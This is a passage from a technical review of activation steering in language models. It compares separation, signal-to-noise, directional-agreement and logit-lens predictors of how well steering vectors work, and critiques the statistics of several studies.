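Braun treats a steering vector as a very restricted function that can only shift every activation by the same amount. Such a shift can turn one answer's activation into the other's only if the training differences point in similar directions. Their lengths should also be similar, so that one steering strength suits most inputs. The lengths were fairly similar. They formed a single bell-shaped peak in every dataset, and their relative spread was about the same for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. The directions, however, often did not agree. Braun infers that behaviours that steer unreliably lack a single linear direction and may need methods that do more than add a constant, such as multiplying the activation by a matrix.

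However, agreement can also be low when the behaviour is perfectly linear. The two prompts in a pair end in different letters, so each difference contains a behaviour component b plus or minus a letter component c. If the letters are balanced and the components are perpendicular, averaging the differences leaves only b. Yet the cosine between each difference and the average is |b|/√(|b|² + |c|²). It is 0.45 if c is twice as long as b, and 0.24 if c is four times as long, close to the values that Braun's length ratios imply. Computing agreement separately for pairs with the same letter order would show how much of the disagreement comes from the question format.

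Another experiment in the thesis gives reason to doubt that agreement itself causes good steering. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Some had the answer filled in, as usual, while others had an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these. Vectors for the same dataset pointed in different directions, with average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. But datasets that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, and the correlation across datasets exceeded 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types.

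Instructions without a filled-in answer produced very consistent differences. For most datasets, a vector from only 10 such pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. These vectors did not steer better than the rest, probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and adds a similar shift to every difference, whether or not that shift affects the answer. Braun acknowledges that the test prompts may have favoured vectors built from filled-in answers. Still, these results give no reason to expect that rewording the training prompts to raise agreement will improve steering. Braun suggests that agreement and steerability may have a common cause, a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

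### Four measures on 38 datasets

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of its 38 datasets, 26 concern personas, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. The persona datasets come from the collection that Tan and Braun had used. Bhattarai and Alhanai used half of each dataset to build the vector and measure separation, and the other half to measure the steerability slope. They repeated this at many layers, counting each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

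Their main predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (T₊ + T₋)

T₊ and T₋ are the total variances of the two classes, summed over all entries of the activation. SNR equals 1/(2 × CDNV), where CDNV is the separation measure from the traffic study. The two traffic models would have SNRs of 0.53 and 0.20. Like CDNV, and unlike d′, SNR includes spread in every direction.

The second predictor is directional agreement, as in Braun's work. The third, manifold capacity, is higher when the two clouds of activations remain linearly separable after projection onto fewer random dimensions. The fourth, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many dimensions the paired differences occupy. The table gives the range, across the six models, of each predictor's Pearson correlation with the slope.

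| Predictor | No control | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor. SNR has the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement has a slightly higher Spearman correlation in all six. The choice between the two predictors matters little in practice.

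Middle layers may both separate the classes better and respond better to steering, so pooling layers could produce a correlation even if separation did not predict which behaviours steer well. Controlling for layer removes each layer's average and compares datasets at the same depth, which is the comparison that matters for choosing behaviours. With this control, the correlation with SNR barely falls. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also controlled for layer and found that a predictor based on the logit lens kept a partial correlation of 0.51 over 130 observations.

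Controlling for dataset, by contrast, compares layers within one dataset, so depth could still be a common cause of any remaining correlation. Bhattarai and Alhanai never apply both controls at once. Doing so would show whether unusually high separation for a given dataset and layer goes with an unusually high slope.

The study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each layer adds only a small update to the residual stream and neighbouring layers therefore give nearly the same measurement. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation with SNR is 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.74. If the 38 datasets were the only independent observations, the interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.83. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but its strength would be much less certain.

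The persona results also reuse questions from earlier studies, so they are not a fully independent replication. The safety and truthfulness datasets are a better test. Correlations with SNR were 0.77 to 0.90 for safety and 0.69 to 0.86 for truthfulness. But there are only five truthfulness datasets, so most of the variation within that group must come from differences between layers.

Vector length is a possible confounder here too, because the slope is the change per unit of λ and the vectors have different lengths. Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the squared length of v with the slope on the persona datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.72, and in the smaller Qwen model, length correlated with the slope more strongly than SNR did. In the two Llama models, length gave correlations of −0.03 and 0.12, while SNR gave 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore can't explain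 the result in Llama, but it may explain much of it in Qwen and Gemma. Repeating the sweeps with vectors of equal length, relative to the activations at each layer, would show whether it does.

### Does separation show that the direction is right?

Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that separation predicts steering because it indicates how close v is to the model's true direction for the behaviour. Nobody knows that direction in a real model, so they generated artificial activations. Each activation was the sum of one target direction, whose average strength differed between the classes, and 20 to 120 background directions with random strengths. Over 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, SNR had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and the target direction, and −0.33 with the number of active background directions.

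The high correlation follows almost automatically from the design. Let D be the true distance between the class means, T the total variance of each class and n the number of pairs. If the activations are drawn independently, sampling error adds about 2T/n to the squared length of v:

|v|² ≈ D² + 2T/n

The squared cosine between v and the target direction is D²/|v|², and SNR is |v|²/(2T). Combining them gives:

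cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 implies a cosine of 0.71, and an SNR of 0.05 implies 0.97. In these data, only sampling error turns v away from the target, and SNR measures how large that error is relative to the signal.

Sampling error is a smaller problem in real datasets, where Braun found that vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. A more serious problem is a second trait that also differs between the classes, like maleness in the earlier French example. Adding pairs would not remove this trait, which would raise SNR while pulling v away from the intended direction. The artificial data can't contain this error because the background directions have the same distribution in both classes. The experiment therefore supports using SNR to detect noisy vectors, but it doesn't show that a vector that separates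 the classes well represents the right concept.

### Predicting the strength that a dictionary feature needs

Directions from a sparse autoencoder don't come from two classes, so there is no separation to measure. *Look Before You Steer* tests whether a direction's position among the autoencoder's other directions predicts how easily it steers. It measures this ease by the minimum effective strength, the smallest of eight positive strengths (from 0.25 to 20) at which the refusal rate on 100 prompts rises by at least 10 percentage points.

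The table gives Spearman correlations between three predictors and the minimum effective strength, leaving out features that never reached the threshold. The first predictor is the highest cosine between a feature's direction and any other direction in the dictionary. The second, neighbour density, is the average cosine with the 50 nearest directions. The third, co-activation, measures how closely the feature's activity on a set of prompts follows that of other features. A negative correlation means that features with higher values of a predictor needed less steering.

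| Model and layer | Features | Highest cosine | Neighbour density | Co-activation | Cross-validated R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.299 | −0.288 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 89 | −0.404 | −0.435 | 0.151 | −0.005 |
| Gemma 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.425 | −0.512 | 0.147 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.490 | −0.546 | 0.313 | 0.025 |
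| Gemma 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.409 | −0.327 | 0.141 | −0.698 |
| Llama 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.266 | −0.188 | −0.124 | |
| Llama 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.163 | −0.220 | −0.134 | |

Features with close neighbours were easier to steer in all seven conditions. Co-activation did not reliably predict ease of steering. Its highest correlation, 0.313, arose because 59 of the 75 features in that condition never became active on the prompts and all scored exactly zero.

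To compute the cross-validated R-squared, one fits a regression with all three predictors on some of the features, predicts the minimum strength of the rest, and compares the errors with those from always guessing the mean. The best value was 0.068 and two were negative, so the geometry could be used to roughly rank features but not to choose a strength. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid of strengths, and 87 of the 88 features in the first condition did need a strength of 2, 3 or 5. But a coarse grid also makes ranks less precise, so it doesn't fully explain why the R-squared is 0.025 when the rank correlation is −0.546.

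Leaving out the features that never reached the threshold makes the geometry look better at predicting steering. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma, 27 of 100 features failed, and including them as ties for the highest strength weakens the correlation with neighbour density from −0.512 to −0.222. The failed features are the ones a user would most want to rule out in advance. In Qwen3-8B, the failed features tended to have closer neighbours than the others, the reverse of the expected pattern. Among the 98 that worked, the correlation was about 0.01.

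The neighbours may matter because of what they represent. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the mean refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Adding an easily steered feature therefore also adds some of its refusal-related neighbours. If this is the mechanism, having many unrelated neighbours would not make a feature easier to steer. The experiments cover only refusal, so they can't test this.

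### A null result in free text

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the separation of positive and negative examples and the average judged trait score under steering. The Pearson correlation was −0.045, the Spearman correlation was −0.122, and a regression of trait score on separation had an R-squared of 0.002. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is about −0.32 to 0.24, well below the correlations of 0.7 or more that Bhattarai and Alhanai report.

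However, the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak's separation isn't divided by the spread within each class, so it is closer to vector length than to d′ or SNR. They also describe it once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. The second would compare how strongly the texts were judged to express the trait, and might not involve activations.

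Their outcome, an average trait score, is also less suitable for this test than a slope, which excludes the model's behaviour without steering. The average includes that baseline, so a trait the model already shows strongly can score high even if the vector adds little. The many incoherent answers make the scores even less reliable. The null result is good evidence that an unscaled difference does not predict judged performance, but only weak evidence about d′.

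Bas and Novak also observed that the differences shrank as they added training examples, while steering improved. The formula for the length of v predicts the shrinkage. With few examples, sampling error makes v longer without making it more accurate, and the extra length disappears as n grows. Comparing raw vector lengths is therefore especially misleading when behaviours have different numbers of training examples.

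### Two meanings of R-squared

In a regression across behaviours, each point is one behaviour, and R-squared measures how well a property such as d′ predicts an outcome such as the slope. This differs from the R-squared of a response curve, where each point is one steering strength and a high value means that a straight line fits one vector's readouts well. When Bhattarai and Alhanai pool all their models, SNR has a correlation of 0.76 with the slope, so it accounts for 58% of the variation in slopes, but this doesn't show how straight any of the underlying curves are.

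For example, suppose three behaviours have a d′ of 1, 2 and 3 and slopes of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Regressing slope on d′ across the behaviours gives an R-squared of 1. Yet each response curve could be a single jump halfway along the seven usual strengths, in which case a straight line fitted to it would have an R-squared of 0.75. Conversely, all three curves could be straight while their slopes were unrelated to d′. The minimum effective strength doesn't show whether a response is linear either, because a gradual rise and an abrupt jump can cross the threshold at the same point.

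Researchers could use existing data to test whether separation predicts how straight the steering response is. The seven average logit differences used to fit each steerability slope also give an R-squared, which could be correlated with d′ across datasets. The analysis would need to account for the slope, because noise lowers R-squared more when the slope is small. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and the usual seven strengths, a straight response has an expected fitted R-squared of about 0.96 if its slope is 2 and 0.58 if its slope is 0.5. Separation could therefore appear to predict straightness only because it predicts the slope. Comparing datasets with similar slopes, or testing the curvature of each response directly, would avoid this problem.

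## Experiments in which decoding and steering come apart

Across many behaviours, steering effects tend to be larger when the classes are better separated. However, some experiments find features that can be decoded almost perfectly with a probe but barely change under steering, and another reports successful steering where the logit lens detects nothing. Almost all of these experiments measure the size or success of steering at only one strength, or at the best of several, so they provide only indirect evidence about linearity.

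### A perfect probe that steers nothing

In the earlier example with two-entry activations, steering along either the probe's direction or the difference of means left the output unchanged. The two directions can also have different effects on the output. Suppose again that the model's logit difference is the first entry, x, and that the training set has four examples.

| Class | x | y |
|---|---|---|
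| Positive | 3 | 1 |
| Positive | −1 | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | −1 |
| Negative | −3 | −1 |

Unpenalised logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line y = 0. The probe therefore has direction (0, 1) and classifies every example correctly. Adding λ(0, 1) to an activation changes y but not x, so the logit difference is the same for every λ.

The difference of means, (2, 2), is a worse probe. Its scores (proportional to x + y) are 4 and 0 for the positive examples and 0 and −4 for the negative ones, and the tie at 0 lowers the area under the ROC curve to 0.875. But it is the better steering vector, because adding λ(2, 2) raises the logit difference by 2λ.

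The logistic probe does not use x because x varies so much within each class that it predicts the label poorly. That variation does not affect whether the output depends on x.

### Probes of similar accuracy with different effects

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a gap between decoding and steering in Llama 2. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and tested the probes' directions on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then measured the change in the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They scaled this change so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as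 it normally labels false ones.

The probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, when the probes were trained on cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true, while the difference of means scored 0.77. The difference of means scored higher in all ten such comparisons in that model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and logistic regression scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

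Part of the gap comes from vector length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. This makes the difference-of-means vector equal to the full difference between the class means, while a vector in any other direction is only the projection of that difference, shorter by a factor of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The logistic-regression vectors were therefore shorter and pointed in a different direction.

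Probe accuracy also predicted steering poorly among difference-of-means vectors. Adding "x is smaller than y" statements to a training set of "x is larger than y" statements made the probe more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it lowered the score for steering the model's answer from false to true from 0.71 to 0.26.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text, so that longer vectors had no advantage. They also tested directions between one suited to classification and the difference of means, using the formula (Σ + cI)⁻¹Δμ. Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. Increasing c moves the direction toward the difference of means.

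In the two-dimensional example, setting c to the average within-class variance, 2, gives a direction proportional to (1, 3). This direction still separates the classes perfectly, but steers only 45% as strongly as a difference of means of the same length. In the real models, near the same setting of c, the best truthfulness probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98, but steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means.

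The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering. Still, they tested both concepts at ten depths in three models, and in 59 of the 60 combinations the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing was.

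Probe and difference-of-means directions can be similar. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the logistic-regression and difference-of-means vectors for compassion had average cosines of 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. Changing how the direction is chosen does not always improve steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction for answer correctness, including a probe and a difference of means. In its small evaluations, the effect grew with steering strength, but the outputs did not change in the intended direction.

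### Ranking methods on detection and steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ranked methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, they measured the area under the ROC curve on labelled texts. For steering, a judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored it on five others.

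| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
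| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks at once. The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the wanted responses more likely. If prompting is excluded, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight methods.

The two sparse-autoencoder rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the feature was chosen. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe's low score is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues set each strength as a multiple of the method's largest activation on the detection data, so the 14 strengths may cover different ranges of vector length for different methods.

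### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small step along v into three factors. Let J be the Jacobian from the steered activation to the output logits, and let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the total probability of the concept's words is then approximately:

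SD(Jv) × SD(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the logits, and is zero for the probe's direction in the two-dimensional example. The second, responsiveness, equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of the concept's words, so it is close to zero when the model is very unlikely to use them. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours the concept's words over others.

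Across four models and 50 concepts, difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length. On ordinary web text, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. For very small steps, these results follow from the formula, so the experiment mainly confirms that the formula remains useful at practical steering strengths.

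Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering scores improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of existing methods, because the restriction removes the low-capacity directions without otherwise changing the training procedure.

### The logit lens as a predictor

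In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa proposes replacing the trained probe with the model's own output matrix. The main measure is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the correct answer above every other token. Billa combines this with the accuracy gained by a small trained network and the model's sensitivity to random nudges, and calls the three measures the Linear Accessibility Profile.

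The first experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts with one-token answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. For each family, Billa picked one answer, such as "November", then took the mean activation of the prompts with that answer and subtracted the mean activation of all other prompts. Adding the resulting vector to the other prompts' activations should make "November" more likely.

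A logistic-regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer in all five families. Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering followed a similar pattern to logit-lens accuracy. At layer 13, steering raised the target's probability by 0.006 in arithmetic and by 0.000 in the other four families. In the earliest module of the traffic model, the probe also did well and steering did worse, but the gap was much smaller.

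Class imbalance could explain much of the 93% accuracy. If the probe's two classes were the target and non-target prompts, always guessing "not the target" would be 98% accurate for sequences, where only 10 of 433 prompts have the answer "November", and 90% accurate for geography. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the 2,304 dimensions, but the scores are cross-validated, and dimensionality would explain high accuracy only on training examples. A measure unaffected by class imbalance, such as the area under the ROC curve, would show how much the probe can decode from the early layers.

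The next table gives the increase in the target's probability at the best layer and at layers chosen by three rules. Billa omitted two families from the probe column because they had fewer than ten target prompts.

| Family | Best layer | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Next-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | |
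| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Steering at the probe's best layer had a near-zero effect only in sequences, although Billa states this more generally. In arithmetic, it achieved 87% of the best effect. Steering at the layer chosen by the logit lens did better in all three families. These choices exclude the last layer, where the lens's accuracy is unreliable. Without that exclusion, the lens's choice would have achieved 0.1% of the best effect in geography. Always steering at the next-to-last layer, which requires no diagnostic, achieved at least 79% of the best effect in every family.

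### Controlling for depth

Depth could explain the link between logit-lens accuracy and steering, since both rise towards the end of the network. Across 130 combinations of layer and family, their Spearman correlation was 0.78. Controlling for layer number reduced this to a partial correlation of 0.51. Within families, the partial correlation ranged from 0.37 for geography, which was not significant, to 0.87 for sequences.

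This control removes only a straight-line trend with depth. Two quantities that are both 0 up to layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 would have a partial correlation of exactly 1, even if depth alone determined them. Billa also shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each family 10,000 times and never obtained a correlation as high as 0.78. But shuffling also destroys the trend with depth, so any two quantities that rise together would pass this test. In a third check, restricted to layers with some logit-lens accuracy, the correlation stayed positive while layer number no longer distinguished effective layers. This check comes closest to ruling out depth as the explanation, but the paper gives no figure for it.

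### Comparing concepts

Comparing concepts avoids the problem, because each concept contributes only its highest logit-lens accuracy and its largest steering effect. Billa first tried this with the original kinds of prompts and found a correlation of 0.18 between the two measures (p = 0.54). These figures imply about 14 comparisons and a 95% interval from roughly −0.39 to 0.65. Billa attributes the null result to differences in format, number of possible answers and number of target prompts.

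The next attempt used 25 new families with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and the same layout of about 88 prompts per answer. Up to 24 had usable steering results. The table gives the Spearman correlations for all of these families and for those whose peak logit-lens accuracy exceeded 0.1.

| Model | All families (number) | Peak above 0.1 (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
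| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Many families have almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation between the two. On Gemma, the 12 families below the cut-off never gained more than 0.024 in probability. Among the other 12, the correlation is 0.52. Neither this nor Pythia's 0.50 is significant. Billa describes the weaker result as a feature of smaller models, but Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five, has the highest correlation.

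The measure is therefore good for screening out vectors that will have no effect, but on two of the five models it does not reliably predict which of the remaining vectors will work best. It may also be less useful outside the matched format, because the behaviours a user chooses will differ in layout, as the original families did.

### The output-alignment argument

Billa's explanation builds on the earlier derivation that the output matrix responds linearly. Ignoring the final normalisation and any remaining layers, steering with a vector d should work if the output matrix turns d into a high score for the target word. Billa tested this and found that, in three models, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect.

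Logit-lens accuracy predicted the effect better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90, although it doesn't involve d. Something besides alignment must therefore contribute, most likely how readily the model already produces the answer words. The logit lens can rank a word first only if the model is likely to produce it. The gain in probability also depends on this, as Shafran and Geva's responsiveness factor makes explicit. Scoring the same runs by logit difference would show how much of the correlation remains without that dependence.

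Results from other models fit this reading. Logit-lens accuracy on Gemma predicted steering effects on Qwen-7B (0.85) and Llama-8B (0.88) about as well as each model's own accuracy did. Geometry specific to one model can't explain this, but it could happen if some answer words are natural in every model.

Billa discusses two exceptions, both with moderate logit-lens accuracy but little steering effect. For parity (even or odd), accuracy peaked at 0.27, but steering raised the target word's probability by less than 0.01. Applying the output matrix to the parity vector ranked the target word about 13,000th to 15,000th among some 256,000 tokens, which supports the alignment argument. However, the vector was also only 13.9 units long, compared with 112.5 for the vector that distinguishes Europe from Asia, and Billa did not rescale it.

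The other exception, gender (he or she), may not be an exception, because the paper gives two different figures for it. The increase is 0.012 in the main text but 0.151 in the appendix, which would be the third-largest effect of all the families on Gemma. The explanation given for the smaller figure is that the target already had a probability of about 0.4, leaving little room for improvement. This is doubtful, because a probability of 0.4 could still rise by 0.6, and p(1 − p), the rate at which the probability changes with the target's logit, is close to its maximum there.

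### Steering where the logit lens fails

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) mostly found tasks in which steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer, having expected the reverse. The study used function vectors, which encode a task rather than an answer. For the capital-cities task, Nadaf took the mean activation for prompts with 15 correct country-capital examples, subtracted the mean for prompts with 15 incorrect ones, and added the result to the activations for a prompt with no examples.

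Nadaf tested steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks, including antonyms, translation into Spanish, plurals and spelling words backwards, each with eight prompt templates. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering accuracy is the share of correct answers at the best layer and strength. Logit-lens accuracy is how often the correct first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at the best layer, without steering. A method counted as successful on a task if its accuracy exceeded 10%.

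The first column below gives Nadaf's counts, which appear to be based on steering accuracy with the best of the eight templates, although the paper defines success by their average. For example, hypernyms (naming the category a thing belongs to) count as a steering success in the base Llama, where accuracy averages 8.5% across the templates and reaches 40% with the best one. The second column applies the paper's definition to the published averages and keeps Nadaf's verdicts for the logit lens.

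| Outcome | Published count | Count by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 | 9 |
| Only the logit lens succeeds | 3 | 8 |
| Both fail | 1 | 2 |

According to the abstract, steering beats the logit lens "for every task on every model", a stronger claim than either column supports. The three published reverse cases contradict it, because the logit lens exceeds 10% in each and steering does not. Nadaf later makes an exception for reversing the sentiment of a sentence, where the logit lens only has to tell positive from negative and would be right half the time by chance. This exception covers one of the three cases, and the other two are spelling words backwards in both versions of Mistral. When cases are counted by average accuracy, five of the eight reverse cases remain after leaving out sentiment, so the imbalance between the two kinds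 of failure is modest.

The scoring also favours steering. A steered answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the logit lens succeeds only if it finds the answer's first token immediately. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction. Yet when Nadaf applied it after steering the base Llama on capitals, its success rate was at most 7.8%, while steering accuracy averaged 67%. If both figures describe the same runs, the answer must usually have appeared later in the text or as a different token from the one the logit lens was scored on.

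The problem is worst for the task of naming a word's first letter, which accounts for three of the ten published cases and has the largest gap, 96% against 5%. If scoring only checks whether the letter appears in the output, repeating the input word would count as correct.

Even where the scoring is fair, a failure of the logit lens doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. Without steering or examples, the base Llama produced the right capital only 8% of the time, but with five examples it reached 84%. The information was evidently in the model, but without examples the model was usually not about to output it. Nadaf did not train linear probes, so "not decodable" here means only that applying the output matrix did not recover the answer.

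### Answer directions and task vectors

Billa's and Nadaf's results are easier to reconcile given that their vectors do different things. Billa's vector for "November" pushes one fixed word, whatever the prompt asks. It works best near the output, where few layers remain to alter it. Nadaf's vector for capitals averages over prompts with different answers, so it can't favour Paris over Rome. At most, it can make the model answer with a capital, and the later layers must still determine which one. This would explain why function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8 in Llama, while the logit lens decoded the answers only at layers 28 to 32.

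Billa and Nadaf also define success differently. Billa adds the vector at its original length and records the average gain in one word's probability. Nadaf searches over layers and strengths from 0.5 to 5, then counts correct answers, with the correct answer changing from prompt to prompt. A vector could do well on Nadaf's measure and badly on Billa's, since making the right answer more likely for each country need not make any one city more likely on average.

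Billa predicts that difference-of-means steering will have negligible effects when logit-lens accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer, and recommends steering at the layer where accuracy is highest. But Nadaf's difference-of-means vectors work well at layers where logit-lens decoding fails. Billa's rule may hold for making a particular word more likely, but not for steering in general.

The difference in layers was measured, as was the correlation between the target's score under Billa's vectors and the vectors' effect. Nadaf's claim that function vectors encode "computational instructions" is an interpretation. The main evidence for it is that the output matrix turns even very effective function vectors into meaningless lists of tokens. But averaging over many answers would remove any one answer from the vector, and an output matrix made for the last layer may turn any early-layer vector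 into nonsense. Extracting both kinds of vector from the same prompts and adding them at every layer would test the explanation directly, but neither study does this.

Nadaf's second proposal, that function vectors work by different mechanisms in different model families, is also a conjecture. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the logit lens's accuracy on the colours of objects from 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the accuracy on tasks where the logit lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answers into the residual stream in Mistral, and redirect attention or feed-forward computation in the other two. Nadaf also swapped activations between runs steered with vectors from the right and wrong templates, which restored accuracy at particular layers for easy tasks but did not identify the components responsible. Testing individual attention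 heads, which Nadaf leaves to future work, could identify them.
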